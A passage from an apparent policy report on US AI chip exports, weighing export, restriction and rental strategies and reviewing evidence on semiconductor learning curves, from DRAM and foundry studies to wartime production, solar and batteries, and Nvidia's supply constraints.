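Ball also worried that the government might help finance data centres abroad, only for their owners to run Chinese models in them. Ball said that this would sell more American compute but be, if anything, "a strategic loss". The "full stack" requirement was meant to prevent it. Ball had in mind something like OpenAI for Countries, an initiative in which, roughly, Nvidia supplies the chips, the data-centre builder Crusoe puts up the building, Oracle operates it and OpenAI runs its own models there. Ball's worry applies again to any of the program's new single deals that are mostly hardware.

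Winter-Levy and Tawil warn that the program may back deals companies would have made anyway. Subsidizing such a sale adds nothing to output, so the warning matters for volume too. They want the administration to treat the program as a tool of economic statecraft instead.

Winter-Levy's more detailed recommendations appeared three months earlier, in IFP's *America's AI Exports Program*. The two agencies likely to finance the program have about $305 billion to lend over six years for projects of every kind, while IFP expected the largest American cloud companies to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. The report therefore recommends spending the money in countries where American and Chinese companies are competing closely, such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, and leaving out Europe and the Gulf, where American companies are already strong or expanding fast. It also recommends that Commerce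 judge success by how much customers use the data centres and whether they renew their contracts. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Kenya in May 2024, but construction had reportedly not started by September 2025, partly because there were too few customers.

For countries that are not close allies, IFP prefers cloud services that American companies operate. These are quicker to set up than new data centres, can grow with demand, and keep earning revenue. They also leave less of an opening for Chinese companies, which can put their own software on hardware that a customer owns. The November licence rule, which exempts American companies, also favours these services in Brazil and Indonesia, two of the markets IFP would prioritise.

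### Why some buyers refuse to rent

Renting out chips appeals to Washington because Washington can then cut off customers, which is also the main reason for customers to turn the offer down. Buyers saw this happen in 2026, when the Trump administration cut off foreign access to Anthropic's latest models. The EU official in charge of technology sovereignty called it "another wake-up call", according to Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*. Brookings counts some 46 countries putting government money into about 135 "sovereign AI" projects, meant to give them AI under their own control. A source in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) warned that restrictions on one company can have unintended effects on the rest of the American stack.

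Other buyers worry about who can see their data. In April, CNAS (2026) wrote that governments fear both American "kill switches" and access to their data under American law, and that Washington's assurances won't be enough to reassure them. Building the data centre in the customer's country helps with laws that require data to stay there. But as CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out, the underlying chips, models and cloud infrastructure often remain under American control.

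CNAS and IFP both recommend confidential computing, a hardware feature that protects data while the chip is processing it, even from the cloud company. Buyers would get privacy, but the American company would still decide how much compute they could use, and the kill switch would remain. The feature also weakens the case for exporting, because developers cannot learn from customer data that the provider cannot see. Reluctant buyers won over by the added privacy would increase chip volume but contribute little usage feedback. It would also be harder for a cloud company to tell what a customer was training.

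### Where the three positions part

| Issue | Export first | Restrict | Rent or attach conditions | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better American chips | Foreign sales pay for them | Sales give China more than they give Nvidia | Renting keeps most of the volume | How much do extra sales improve the next chip? |
| Huawei | Nvidia's absence builds it up | Equipment controls hold it back | Renting can meet some Chinese demand | Would Huawei improve more slowly if Nvidia sold in China? |
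| Model users | American chips bring in the rest of the stack | A sold chip runs any model | Tie chips to American models or cloud | Do chip buyers go on to use American models? |
| Timing | Long-run market share matters most | A few years' delay can be decisive | Keep the option to cut access later | How soon will very capable AI arrive? |
| Control | Dependence gives influence | A compute lead is worth more | Contracts give influence | Can sellers enforce conditions that buyers will accept? |

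## How fast chip costs fall as output grows

The 20 percent learning rate in the earlier examples was illustrative, but it is close to what economists have measured for chips. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied makers of memory chips from the 1970s to the early 1990s. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, studied foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, of which TSMC is the largest. Both estimated a learning rate of 20 percent or slightly more. The studies agree less closely than these figures suggest, because estimates for a single type of memory chip range from 1 to 36 percent depending on the method.

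### What a chip factory learns

A chip factory prints many copies of a chip onto a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, tests them and throws away the ones that don't work. Yield is the share that do. Processing a wafer costs about the same however many of its chips turn out to work, so

cost per working chip = cost of the wafer ÷ (chips per wafer × yield)

Suppose a wafer costs $12,000 and holds 60 chips. At a 10 percent yield, the factory gets six working chips at $2,000 each. At 50 percent, each working chip costs $400, and at 90 percent, about $222.

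Early in a memory chip's life, as much as 90 percent of output could be faulty, according to Irwin and Klenow, but with experience the failure rate could drop below 10 percent. They cite an OECD estimate that yield, the share of chips that work, accounted for roughly 80 percent of the cost of making a common type of memory chip in 1982.

Making a chip takes many steps, and a speck of dust or a slightly misaligned pattern at any of them can ruin it. Engineers trace failures to a particular machine or step, adjust it and run more wafers, and each wafer gives them some evidence about what is going wrong. IBM's engineers compared the sources of lost yield at two factories, one in Germany and one in Vermont, that made the same memory chip, and yields rose at both.

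Yield can't go above 100 percent, though, so a factory already at 90 percent can cut its cost per chip by at most another tenth by improving yield. The learning-curve formula has no such limit. Further savings have to come from things like faster processing or cheaper materials. Manufacturers should therefore learn most from extra volume when a process is new, which is a reason to expect less learning from sales of an older chip such as the H200.

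High yield is also a poor sign of how advanced a factory is. In a survey of chip buyers from 2005 to 2008, every order from Chinese factories had a yield above 75 percent, compared with 89 percent of Taiwanese orders and 78 percent of American ones. Goldberg and colleagues suggest this is because China mostly made older chips, while Taiwan was making the newest ones and still had most of the learning left to do.

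### Memory chips, 1974 to 1992

Before 1994, the usual estimate was that chip costs fell 28 percent with each doubling of output. The economists Baldwin and Krugman, for example, used that figure in a simulation of the memory-chip trade. Irwin and Klenow traced it through a 1983 congressional report to a 1974 *Business Week* article and a 1979 Commerce Department study. The Commerce study took its data from a Morgan Stanley newsletter and compared average prices with total output, controlling for nothing else.

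Irwin and Klenow had much better data. They used quarterly prices and shipments for seven generations of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, from the 4K chip to the 16M chip. (The names give each chip's capacity in bits.) The shipment data covered 32 firms, with an average of 18 making each type. There are eight sets of results because they treated a 5-volt version of the 16K chip separately.

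No firm's costs were available, so they inferred them from prices. In their model firms sell identical chips at one market price, and a firm with a larger market share earns a larger markup:

cost = price × (1 − market share ÷ 1.8)

The 1.8 is the sensitivity of demand, meaning that a 1 percent rise in price cuts purchases by 1.8 percent. A firm with 18 percent of the market therefore has costs equal to 90 percent of the price. The correction for market share matters because a single firm typically introduced each generation and later faced up to 20 competitors. That competition would have lowered prices even without learning, and a simple comparison of prices with output would count the drop as learning.

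They then related each firm's cost to its experience, E:

E = own output + α × output of other firms in the same country + γ × output of firms abroad

cost = v × E^(−b)

All three outputs are cumulative totals for the chip in question, v covers a firm's lasting advantages or handicaps, and b sets the steepness of the curve, as before. The weights α and γ measure spillover. A weight of 1 would mean that a firm learns as much from a competitor's chip as from one of its own, and a weight of 0 would mean that it learns nothing from a competitor's chip.

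The learning rate averaged 20 percent and ranged from 14 to 29 percent. The weights on competitors' output averaged 0.28 for firms in the same country and 0.32 for firms abroad. A firm therefore learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a competitor making one, and the competitor's country made no clear difference. Irwin and Klenow also found no good evidence for some analysts' claim that Japanese firms learned faster than others.

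Spillover reduces what a firm gains from its own extra output. Suppose a firm has made 10 million chips of one type and its competitors have made 90 million. With weights of 0.3, the firm's experience is

10 + 0.3 × 90 = 37 million

If exports add a million chips to the firm's output, its experience rises by 2.7 percent and its cost falls by about 0.9 percent. The plain learning curve, which counts only the firm's own 10 million chips, gives a 3 percent fall. The two estimates are nearly the same for a company that makes almost all the chips of a given type, as TSMC does with the most advanced chips.

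Spillover also means that some of the benefit goes abroad. Irwin and Klenow point out that a country subsidizing its own chipmakers is partly providing a public good for foreign ones. The same would be true of a country that raised its chipmakers' output through exports.

### Adding a time trend

Costs might have fallen over these years even if output hadn't grown. To check, Irwin and Klenow added to the model a time trend that lets costs change by a steady percentage each quarter, however much a firm produces.

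| Memory chip | Learning rate | Learning rate with a time trend |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 21.5% | 22.0% |
| 16K | 28.7% | 20.1% |
| 16K (5-volt) | 14.0% | 18.5% |
| 64K | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| 256K | 19.6% | 21.3% |
| 1M | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| 4M | 18.7% | 31.5% |
| 16M | 16.0% | 6.7% |

Including the trend lowers the average learning rate only from 20 to 18 percent, and Irwin and Klenow conclude that their results broadly hold up. That seems fair for the five older chips but not for the three newest. With the trend included, the 1M chip's cost falls by about 9 percent a quarter regardless of output, and learning from production almost vanishes. The 4M chip's learning rate rises to 31.5 percent, but only because the model also has costs climbing by about 17 percent a quarter for reasons unrelated to output, which is hard to believe.

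The most likely explanation is that a new chip's cumulative output always rises with time, so a statistical model can fit the data almost as well with either one as the cause of the fall in cost. This problem is worst when the record is short, as it was for the 16M chip, which had 47 observations compared with 623 for the 64K.

Other estimates for DRAM vary just as widely. The economist Kenneth Flamm found a learning rate of 36 percent for the 1M chip, using a single year of data from the six largest producers. Harald Gruber found no significant learning for DRAM after accounting for current output and time. A later discussion paper, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, reports smaller learning effects when its model allows for firms selling several generations at once.

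### Carry-over between memory generations

Irwin and Klenow also tested whether experience with one generation of chip lowered the cost of the next. They estimated that each unit of experience with the 4K chip counted as much as 0.36 units of experience with the 16K chip. For 256K experience applied to the 1M chip, the figure was 0.13.

Those were the only two cases out of seven in which carry-over made a real difference. The weight on 16K experience for 64K production was 0.31, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. The other four weights were zero or very close to it. This fits the history of the industry, in which seven new firms with no production experience entered the DRAM business with the 64K chip while five older ones left.

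A new DRAM generation arrived every three to five years, so Irwin and Klenow concluded that any gains from promoting the industry might be short-lived. If AI chips behaved like DRAM, extra H200 sales would mostly make H200s cheaper and do little for Nvidia's newer chips.

### Foundry chips, 2004 to 2019

The DRAM firms designed and made their own chips, whereas Nvidia designs its processors and pays TSMC to make them. Goldberg and colleagues studied this second kind of business using a survey by the Global Semiconductor Alliance, an industry body, in which companies without factories report what they pay foundries for wafers. The survey has 17,089 responses from 2004 to 2019 and covers about a fifth of the wafers that foundries make for such companies worldwide.

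Because the survey records each foundry's country but not its name, Goldberg and colleagues treat each country as a single supplier, in practice TSMC for Taiwan and SMIC for China. They leave out memory chips. Like Irwin and Klenow, they use a model of competition to infer costs from prices. They control for wages, chip complexity and anything that changes every foundry's costs in the same quarter.

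Their main version of the experience formula has these estimated weights:

E = own output in this technology + 0.18 × own output in other technologies + 0.14 × other countries' output in this technology

A technology here means a combination of wafer size and line width, the nanometre measure used to label chip generations. A foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer it makes itself as from one a foreign foundry makes in the same technology. But foreign output is often more than seven times as large, so it can contribute more learning in total.

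With these weights the learning rate is 22.3 percent. It would be much lower if foundries learned only from their own output.

| What counts as experience | Learning rate | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Own output in the same technology | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Also own output in other technologies | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
| Also other countries' output in the same technology | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

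The large jumps come from how prices behaved when countries entered a technology at different times. At 90 nanometres, Taiwan and Japan started with high prices that fell quickly. China entered later at a much lower price that fell slowly. If only China's own output counts, China appears to learn very little from production. If China began with knowledge that Taiwan and Japan had already gained, that would explain both its low starting price and the slow decline afterward, and the underlying learning curve can be steep.

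Subsidies are the main alternative explanation for the low prices. The model controls for any subsidy that stays constant over the whole period, but China could have subsidized the early stage of production in each technology. Goldberg and colleagues say they can't rule this out, though latecomers from other countries also entered at low prices. To the extent that subsidies explain the low prices, both the spillover estimate and the 22 percent are too high.

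The estimate has also changed a great deal as the research has progressed. *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, NBER, 2024) used data up to 2015 and gave estimates of 3.4 percent within a technology and 4.7 percent with learning across technologies, which the researchers described as small. *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, a 2025 set of slides by Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, gave 44 percent for the full model, with a confidence interval from 21 to 60 percent. The current interval of 16 to 28 percent therefore understates the uncertainty, since it takes the choice of model and data as given. Twenty percent is still a sensible central figure, but any policy conclusion that depends on it should also be checked at 5 and 30 percent.

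A foundry that expects to learn from production has a reason to cut its price early, because winning more orders now lowers its costs later. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that Taiwanese wafers would typically have cost about 9 percent more if suppliers had ignored this, and wafers from other countries 2 to 6 percent more. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, had used the same approach in an earlier job running a chip business, where the company lowered its prices every quarter even when the market didn't require it. So in this period TSMC's customers were getting some of the savings from learning before TSMC's costs had fallen.

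### Why the two studies disagree about carry-over

Irwin and Klenow found that little learning carried over from one DRAM generation to the next, while Goldberg and colleagues found that a foundry's work in one technology lowers its costs in others. Part of the conflict arises because they measured different things. Irwin and Klenow tested whether the previous generation helped the next one. Goldberg and colleagues counted all of a foundry's other technologies, both older and newer. A foundry that makes 90-nanometre and 65-nanometre chips side by side can apply lessons from each to the other, so the foundry result doesn't show specifically that old generations help new ones.

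Learning may also carry over between products more easily at a foundry than at a DRAM maker. One argument from the DRAM era was that learning stays with a particular product, because each needs its own fabrication process and photomasks (the stencils that carry the circuit pattern). A foundry runs several processes at once for many customers, and some of these processes are modified versions of others. According to Goldberg and colleagues, TSMC told investors that its N7+ process would "ride on N7 learning" and that it expected N7 to benefit greatly from the earlier N10.

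Cabral and Leiblein (2001), in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing*, found that chipmakers with experience of the immediately preceding process generation were more likely to adopt the next one, while experience with older generations had no detectable effect. Learning may well carry over between closely related processes but fade quickly after that.

Even where it is real, carry-over doesn't make extra sales very powerful. Suppose a foundry has made 1 million wafers in one technology and 10 million in all its others. Using the weight of 0.18 and leaving out other foundries, its experience is

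1 + 0.18 × 10 = 2.8 million

Exports that add 100,000 wafers, or 10 percent, to a foundry's output in one technology lower its costs in that technology by about 1.3 percent. If no experience carried over between technologies, the reduction would be 3.4 percent, because the same wafers would add proportionally more to a smaller stock of experience. But carry-over also lowers the foundry's starting costs in its next technology by about 0.3 percent.

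Foundry experience accumulates by process, so the relevant total for an Nvidia chip is every wafer TSMC has made in that process, including wafers for phones and for Nvidia's competitors. An extra order for H200s helps every customer using the process a little, and it raises that total by a smaller percentage than it raises Nvidia's own cumulative sales.

### Learning takes engineers

In the formulas, learning happens automatically as wafers go through the factory. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found instead that the learning curve in chipmaking comes from deliberate work to raise yields and cut costs. Irwin and Klenow had written in a footnote that learning might also require monitoring by managers.

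Hatch and Mowery also found that companies lose some knowledge when they move a new process from development into the factory, because part of what engineers learn applies only where they learned it. Companies did better when they had dedicated development facilities, kept them close to the factory and installed the same equipment in both. Once in the factory, a new process also disrupted learning on existing ones, because engineers had to stop working on those to fix it.

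Extra output from exports therefore helps a company learn only if someone has time to study it. If TSMC's best engineers are busy launching the next process, the company may learn very little from making another hundred thousand wafers of an older chip. A company can also speed up learning by hiring more engineers, without selling anything more. Export revenue could help pay for them, but then the benefit comes from the money and depends on whether the company was short of it.

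### What the estimates leave out

None of this research covers today's AI chips. The foundry data end in 2019, and TSMC brought the processes behind the H200 and Blackwell into volume production after that. Foundries should still learn by tracing defects, but the learning rate could be higher or lower than for earlier processes.

Besides a processed wafer, a finished AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked DRAM dies, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Neither study measured learning in stacking or packaging. One bad connection can waste a working processor along with its memory, so there may be a lot to learn while the techniques are new. Wafer data could therefore understate the value of volume for AI chips, though this doesn't show by how much.

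These learning rates also leave out Nvidia's own learning. They are based on cumulative wafers, which measure a foundry's production experience and are little evidence of whether selling more chips makes a company better at designing them. If Huang is right that architecture, networking and software account for most of the improvement between Nvidia's chip generations, the learning rates apply only to the smaller part of that improvement.

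Irwin and Klenow's method for inferring costs from prices would be hard to use on the present market because it works only when firms have spare capacity. They thought this assumption reasonable for their period because, according to American industry figures, between 43 and 78 percent of wafer-making capacity was in use from 1978 to 1992. When buyers compete for scarce chips, prices can stay high while costs fall, so a researcher who inferred costs from prices would miss much of the learning.

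## Whether output itself causes costs to fall

The estimates of about 20 percent for memory chips and foundries describe how costs fell as output grew. Supporters of exporting need to show that making more chips lowers their cost when nothing else changes. Economists call separating the effect of output from other causes an identification problem, and it is unusually hard to solve for learning curves. Most of the best evidence comes from outside the chip industry.

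Suppose a chip's cumulative output doubles every year, and its cost falls 30 percent a year only because equipment makers keep selling better tools. Plotting cost against cumulative output would then show a perfect learning curve with a learning rate of 30 percent. But if a government relied on that curve and doubled output through exports, the cost would not fall any faster.

Falling costs can also raise output, because people buy more of a chip when it gets cheaper.

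### How large the error can be

The economist William Nordhaus built a simple model of both problems. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set it out in two equations, which in the notation used earlier are:

unit cost = c₁ × n^(−b) × e^(−at)

quantity sold = D × (unit cost)^(−s) × e^(dt)

The first is the learning curve, except that cost also falls at a yearly rate a for reasons unrelated to output. The second describes buyers, whose sensitivity to price is s and whose demand also grows at a yearly rate d whatever the price. Irwin and Klenow took s to be 1.8 for memory chips.

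The model treats price as equal to cost and assumes steady growth, so that yearly and cumulative output grow at the same rate. A researcher who credits output with the whole fall in cost then gets

measured b = (a + bd) ÷ (as + d)

If costs do not fall for outside reasons (a = 0), the measured b equals the true b, even when buyers respond to lower prices. If costs do fall for outside reasons, that response can distort the measured b. In the extreme case, the factory learns nothing from output (b = 0) and demand grows only because prices drop (d = 0). The measured b is then 1 ÷ s. With s at 1.8, that gives a learning rate of 32 percent, which measures buyers' price sensitivity rather than learning.

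A milder example, with invented inputs, is closer to a young chip whose output more than doubles every year. The true learning rate is 7 percent (b = 0.1), a is 0.2, d is 0.3 and s is 1.8. The measured b is then about 0.35, for an apparent learning rate of 21 percent. Exports that added 10 percent to cumulative output would cut unit cost by about 1 percent, but an estimate based on the measured b would put the cut at more than 3 percent.

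Adding a time trend to the analysis, as Irwin and Klenow did, often fails to separate the effect of cumulative output from the effect of time, as happened with their newest memory chips. Cumulative output is a running total, so it smooths out the ups and downs that would distinguish it from the passage of time. In Lafond and colleagues' example of US Air Force contracts between 1942 and 1944, monthly growth in output varied by about 4.7 percentage points around its average, but growth in cumulative output varied by only about 0.6.

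### Sixty-two technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected 10 to 39 years of cost and output data for each of 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium, DRAM and solar power. They fitted several formulas to the data available at past dates and compared the resulting forecasts with what happened.

Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, but a generalized Moore's law, under which cost falls by a steady percentage each year regardless of output, was nearly as accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports a similar result from a later test, in which the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

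The reason is that output grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. The researcher Devendra Sahal had pointed out in 1979 that the two laws are then the same law, with

b = yearly rate of cost decline ÷ yearly growth rate of cumulative output

Nagy and colleagues calculated b this way for each technology and got nearly the same values as when they fitted the learning curve directly. They also tried Nordhaus's formula, which includes both time and output. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

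A long list of industries with neat learning curves is weak evidence that output causes costs to fall. Wright's law and Moore's law give different predictions only when the growth rate of output changes. If solar production suddenly sped up, Wright's law implies that costs would fall faster, while Moore's law implies that they would keep falling at the same rate. Nagy and colleagues had too few such changes in their data to choose between the laws. A large export drive or an export ban would change the growth rate of output.

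### American war production

Lafond and colleagues used US military production in the Second World War to separate the effect of experience from that of time. The military ordered what the battlefield required, largely regardless of price, and orders rose very fast before levelling off and falling. Ford, for example, began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and cut production sharply by the following spring. Labour hours per car kept falling more or less continuously, which fits a curve based on cumulative output better than one based on the current rate of production.

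They assembled three sets of data:

- monthly labour hours per unit for 152 aircraft, ships and vehicles (some of them the same aircraft at different plants)
- unit costs of 523 military products, at one early and one late date
- price indices for contracts across branches of the War Department

Experience still lowered costs on all three measures when a time trend was included. The trend accounted for 33 percent of the fall in labour hours, 60 percent in unit costs and 54 percent in contract prices. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the published version, also concludes that experience and outside progress mattered about equally.

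This is probably the best evidence that output itself lowers costs, but the three results are not equally solid. The result for labour hours holds up under most checks. The result for contract prices disappears when each branch gets its own time trend, although the margin of error is then too wide to rule out the original estimate. Lafond and colleagues also had no monthly figures for research spending, so what they call experience includes any research that grew along with output.

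Wartime factories also mostly made fixed designs. Boeing froze the design of its B-17 bomber after building 134 of the eventual 6,981. Lafond and colleagues caution that this limits how far their results apply to products whose design keeps changing, which would include AI chips.

### The Liberty ships

In four years, 16 shipyards built 2,580 Liberty ships, which were standard American cargo vessels. Output per worker rose about 40 percent a year, and early research found that each doubling of a yard's output cut the labour needed to build a ship by 12 to 24 percent. The economist Robert Lucas said he knew of no better evidence about productivity growth on the job.

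*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) uses the original records of Calship, a large yard in Los Angeles. Its first ship took 1.73 million hours of labour and its last, delivered in May 1944, took about 475,000. Earlier researchers had no figures for equipment, so they used the number of berths as a substitute, and that number hardly changed. But the yard's initial construction accounted for only a third of its total investment. Calship later added bigger cranes, automatic welding and more space for building sections of ships indoors. Cumulative output rose so closely with this spending that earlier estimates had attributed the effect of the spending to output.

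Quality also fell. More than a tenth of the Liberty fleet developed fractures, some of them disastrous, partly because yards paid welders extra for fast work. Calship began building ships before its yard was finished, which made its starting point look worse than it was. After allowing for equipment, quality, production methods and capacity use, Thompson found that learning explained almost none of the gain. In the version he published in the *Journal of Political Economy* (Thompson 2001), he concluded more cautiously that estimates of learning are sensitive to the equipment data and that yards achieved some of the gain by lowering quality.

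This only partly weakens the case for volume. According to Thompson, each major investment at Calship followed an increase in the number of ships the government wanted, such as the 109 more it ordered weeks after Pearl Harbor. Orders therefore raised productivity by bringing in equipment. Foreign orders could do the same if they persuaded TSMC to build better-equipped factories.

Learning rates based on labour hours can greatly exaggerate savings in total cost because they leave out the cost of equipment. Between Calship's first Liberty ship and its last, labour per ship fell by 73 percent, while the cost fell by 29 percent, from $3.8 million to $2.7 million. The exaggeration can be especially large in an industry like chipmaking, where machines do most of the work.

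### Forgetting

Producers can lose the experience they gain from production, though the ordinary learning curve treats it as permanent. The economist Lanier Benkard studied Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner of the 1970s, and found that the labour needed for each plane fell at first, then rose again after Lockheed cut production. His estimates imply that the company lost roughly 4 percent of its accumulated experience every month, or nearly 40 percent a year, and that experience carried over only partly from one version of the plane to the next. Economists call the loss of experience organisational forgetting, which happens as workers leave and those who remain get out of practice.

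The wartime evidence on whether manufacturers lose the benefits of past experience is mixed. Kazuhiro Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 plant in Seattle stopped improving when production slowed, whereas Ford's productivity in making the armoured car kept improving when its production slowed. When Lafond and colleagues let experience fade in their model, the share of progress due to outside causes rose a little, but the model didn't fit the data much better.

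If factories do lose experience over time, a temporary export boom is worth less than a lasting increase in sales. At Benkard's rate, a factory with steady output never accumulates more than about 25 months' worth of experience, and it loses most of what it learned from a single large order within two years. TSMC is less exposed to this loss than Lockheed was, because other customers keep its production lines busy when one stops ordering.

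### A chemicals company that learned on purpose

Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, used a large company's own records of costs and research, which most researchers lack. They estimated learning curves for 221 specialty chemicals, then asked the company's staff why some had become cheaper faster than others.

The link between cost and output was strongest for chemicals on which the company had run specific cost-cutting projects, especially research on how to make them. Production experience generally hadn't prompted that research or supplied the ideas for it. Past output mattered because it helped predict future output, and a cheaper process is worth more to a company that expects to make a lot of the product.

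Under this explanation, volume does cause costs to fall, but what matters is the volume managers expect to sell. A sale that nobody expects to be repeated would lower costs very little. Nvidia's sales to China are an example, since either government can stop them at short notice.

### Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries

Governments created much of the demand in three modern industries through subsidies and other support, so these industries are a closer parallel to an export programme than wartime shipyards are.

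In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, unlike the statisticians, modeled the cost of making a solar module from things engineers can measure, such as its efficiency, and calculated how much changes in each one contributed to the decline in cost. By Trancik's account, better efficiency contributed most from 1980 to 2001, at almost 30 percent of the decline.

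They then linked these changes to research, economies of scale and learning by doing. Economies of scale come from larger factories, while learning by doing includes production improvements that reduce the number of defective cells, according to MIT News. Research mattered most in the early decades, scale became more important after 2001, and learning by doing contributed less than either. Policies that enlarged the market still contributed a lot, because they gave companies a reason to do research and build bigger factories.

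Anderson, Leslie and Wolak studied the cost of installing US wind projects from 2001 to 2015, controlling for input prices, scale and outside technical progress. A company's own projects made its later ones cheaper, but other companies' projects did not. The benefit also faded quickly with time and distance. This learning was much narrower than what Irwin and Klenow or Goldberg and colleagues found in chips, though installing wind turbines has little in common with making chips.

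Wind turbine makers don't publish their manufacturing costs, so Covert and Sweeney (2022), in *Winds of Change*, inferred them from wind farm developers' choices and a model of competition, much as Irwin and Klenow did for memory chips. They also had to account for early price-cutting like TSMC's, which would otherwise make costs look lower than they were.

For electric-car batteries, Panle Jia Barwick and co-authors estimated in 2025 that each doubling of a supplier's experience cuts costs by about 7.5 percent, after allowing for input prices, scale and industry-wide technical progress. Simple comparisons of battery prices with output usually put the figure near 20 percent. Battery costs fell more than 90 percent in about a decade, and at 7.5 percent per doubling a fall that large would take about 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase in output. So most of the decline must have come from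 something other than learning by doing.

### Which cases are most like AI chips

| Case | Apparent learning rate | After allowing for other causes | Part of the gain plausibly due to volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| War production, labour hours | 16% | 14% | About two-thirds |
| War production, unit costs | 7% | 4% | About 40% |
| War production, contract prices | 12% | 7% | Slightly under half |
| Liberty ships, labour hours | 12–24% | Near zero at Calship | Little from learning, much more from investment that orders prompted |
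| Solar modules | About 20% | Not estimated | Little from learning, more from scale and company research |
| Electric-car batteries | About 20% | 7.5% | A minority from learning |

The last column describes the past and depends on how fast output was growing. In the wartime labour-hours data, experience grew about 20 percent a month, so even a moderate learning rate explains most of the improvement. The third column matters more for a decision about exports because it gives the saving to expect from an extra doubling of experience.

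None of these products is a close match for an AI chip. Like today's chip factories, the wartime factories ran near full capacity to meet demand that price did little to restrain, but they made fixed designs with a great deal of labour. The labour-hours figures are therefore the least useful. Batteries and solar modules are better comparisons because automated factories make both in very large numbers and both industries have kept changing their products. Solar cells are also mostly silicon, and their makers must deal with defects, as chipmakers do.

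These comparisons suggest a learning rate well below 20 percent, perhaps 4 to 8 percent. The chip studies deserve more weight because they are about chips and already exclude some of the outside progress, although the foundry estimate depends heavily on how much learning passes between technologies and countries. A learning rate of about 10 percent seems a reasonable central guess for the effect of volume itself, with 5 and 20 percent as plausible alternatives. If exports added a tenth to cumulative output, unit cost would fall by about 1.4 percent at a 10 percent learning rate and 0.7 percent at 5 percent.

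The evidence from the shipyards, the chemicals company and the solar industry suggests that volume can lower costs more by changing what companies invest in than by giving them practice. Exports would have that effect on AI chips only if foreign orders led Nvidia or TSMC to make investments that American orders wouldn't have paid for anyway.

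## What extra export sales add to AI chip development

Nvidia cannot make AI chips fast enough to meet demand, which is a problem for the claim that exports help manufacturers learn. In its report for the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia disclosed "certain supply constraints" as it prepared to ship two generations at once, Blackwell and its successor, Rubin. While suppliers are making all they can, selling a chip in Riyadh means a buyer in Texas doesn't get it, so the export adds no production experience.

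### What limits Nvidia's output

A shortage of wafers, high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging is enough to delay finished chips. The best public evidence of which is scarce is Nvidia's supply commitments, the money it has promised suppliers for future parts and capacity.

| Date | Supply commitments |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50 billion |
| April 2026 | $119 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion |
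| October 2026 | $390 billion |

The October 2025 figure comes from commentary by Nvidia's finance chief, and the latest one from Shilov (2026), *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The July commitments were mainly for memory and manufacturing facilities, a category that doesn't separate wafers from packaging. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call also listed memory and foundry capacity among the constraints. So memory and TSMC's factories both seem to be constraints, but it is hard to tell whether TSMC's wafer production or its packaging is the tighter one.

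Nvidia's production costs are also rising relative to sales, whereas a simple learning curve predicts that unit costs fall as output grows. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year, but the company expects its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) to drop from 74.8 percent to 71 or 72 percent in the current quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. The production cost per dollar of sales would rise by about 13 percent. This doesn't show that learning has stopped, because a new chip generation is usually expensive at first and memory prices have risen. But a change in memory prices could easily outweigh the 1.4 percent or so that exports might save by adding a tenth to cumulative output.

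Nvidia's customers also need land, electricity, buildings and money, and many of the smaller cloud companies cannot borrow enough. In August Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments on data centres in Ohio that OpenAI will rent, the first of which should open in 2028. The deal keeps rivals' chips off the site, which may be enough to explain it. But it also suggests that Nvidia expects chip supply to catch up with demand, after which a lack of powered sites could hold back sales. Exports to countries with spare electricity would then add to total output, which they mostly don't do today.

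### Does an H200 take capacity from newer chips?

Thomas Howell, a trade attorney who consults for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, thinks the displacement worry doesn't apply to the H200. In CSIS's *Export Controls*, he argues that the H200 has a separate supply chain from Vera Rubin, the system built around the Rubin chip. TSMC makes the H200 on its 5-4 nanometre process and Rubin on its 3 nanometre process, and the two chips use different generations of high-bandwidth memory. The H200 uses TSMC's standard advanced packaging, CoWoS, while Rubin uses a larger version, CoWoS-L.

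This argument is reasonable for wafers but weaker for packaging and memory, because the same few companies supply these for both chips and can shift at least some equipment, engineers and floor space between product lines. Howell himself writes that CoWoS-L will require TSMC to restructure its packaging capacity, and that Nvidia is prioritising capacity for its newer chips, which implies that its newer and older chips compete for it. The argument also leaves out Blackwell, which made up most of Nvidia's shipments in July and is made with the same family of TSMC processes as the H200.

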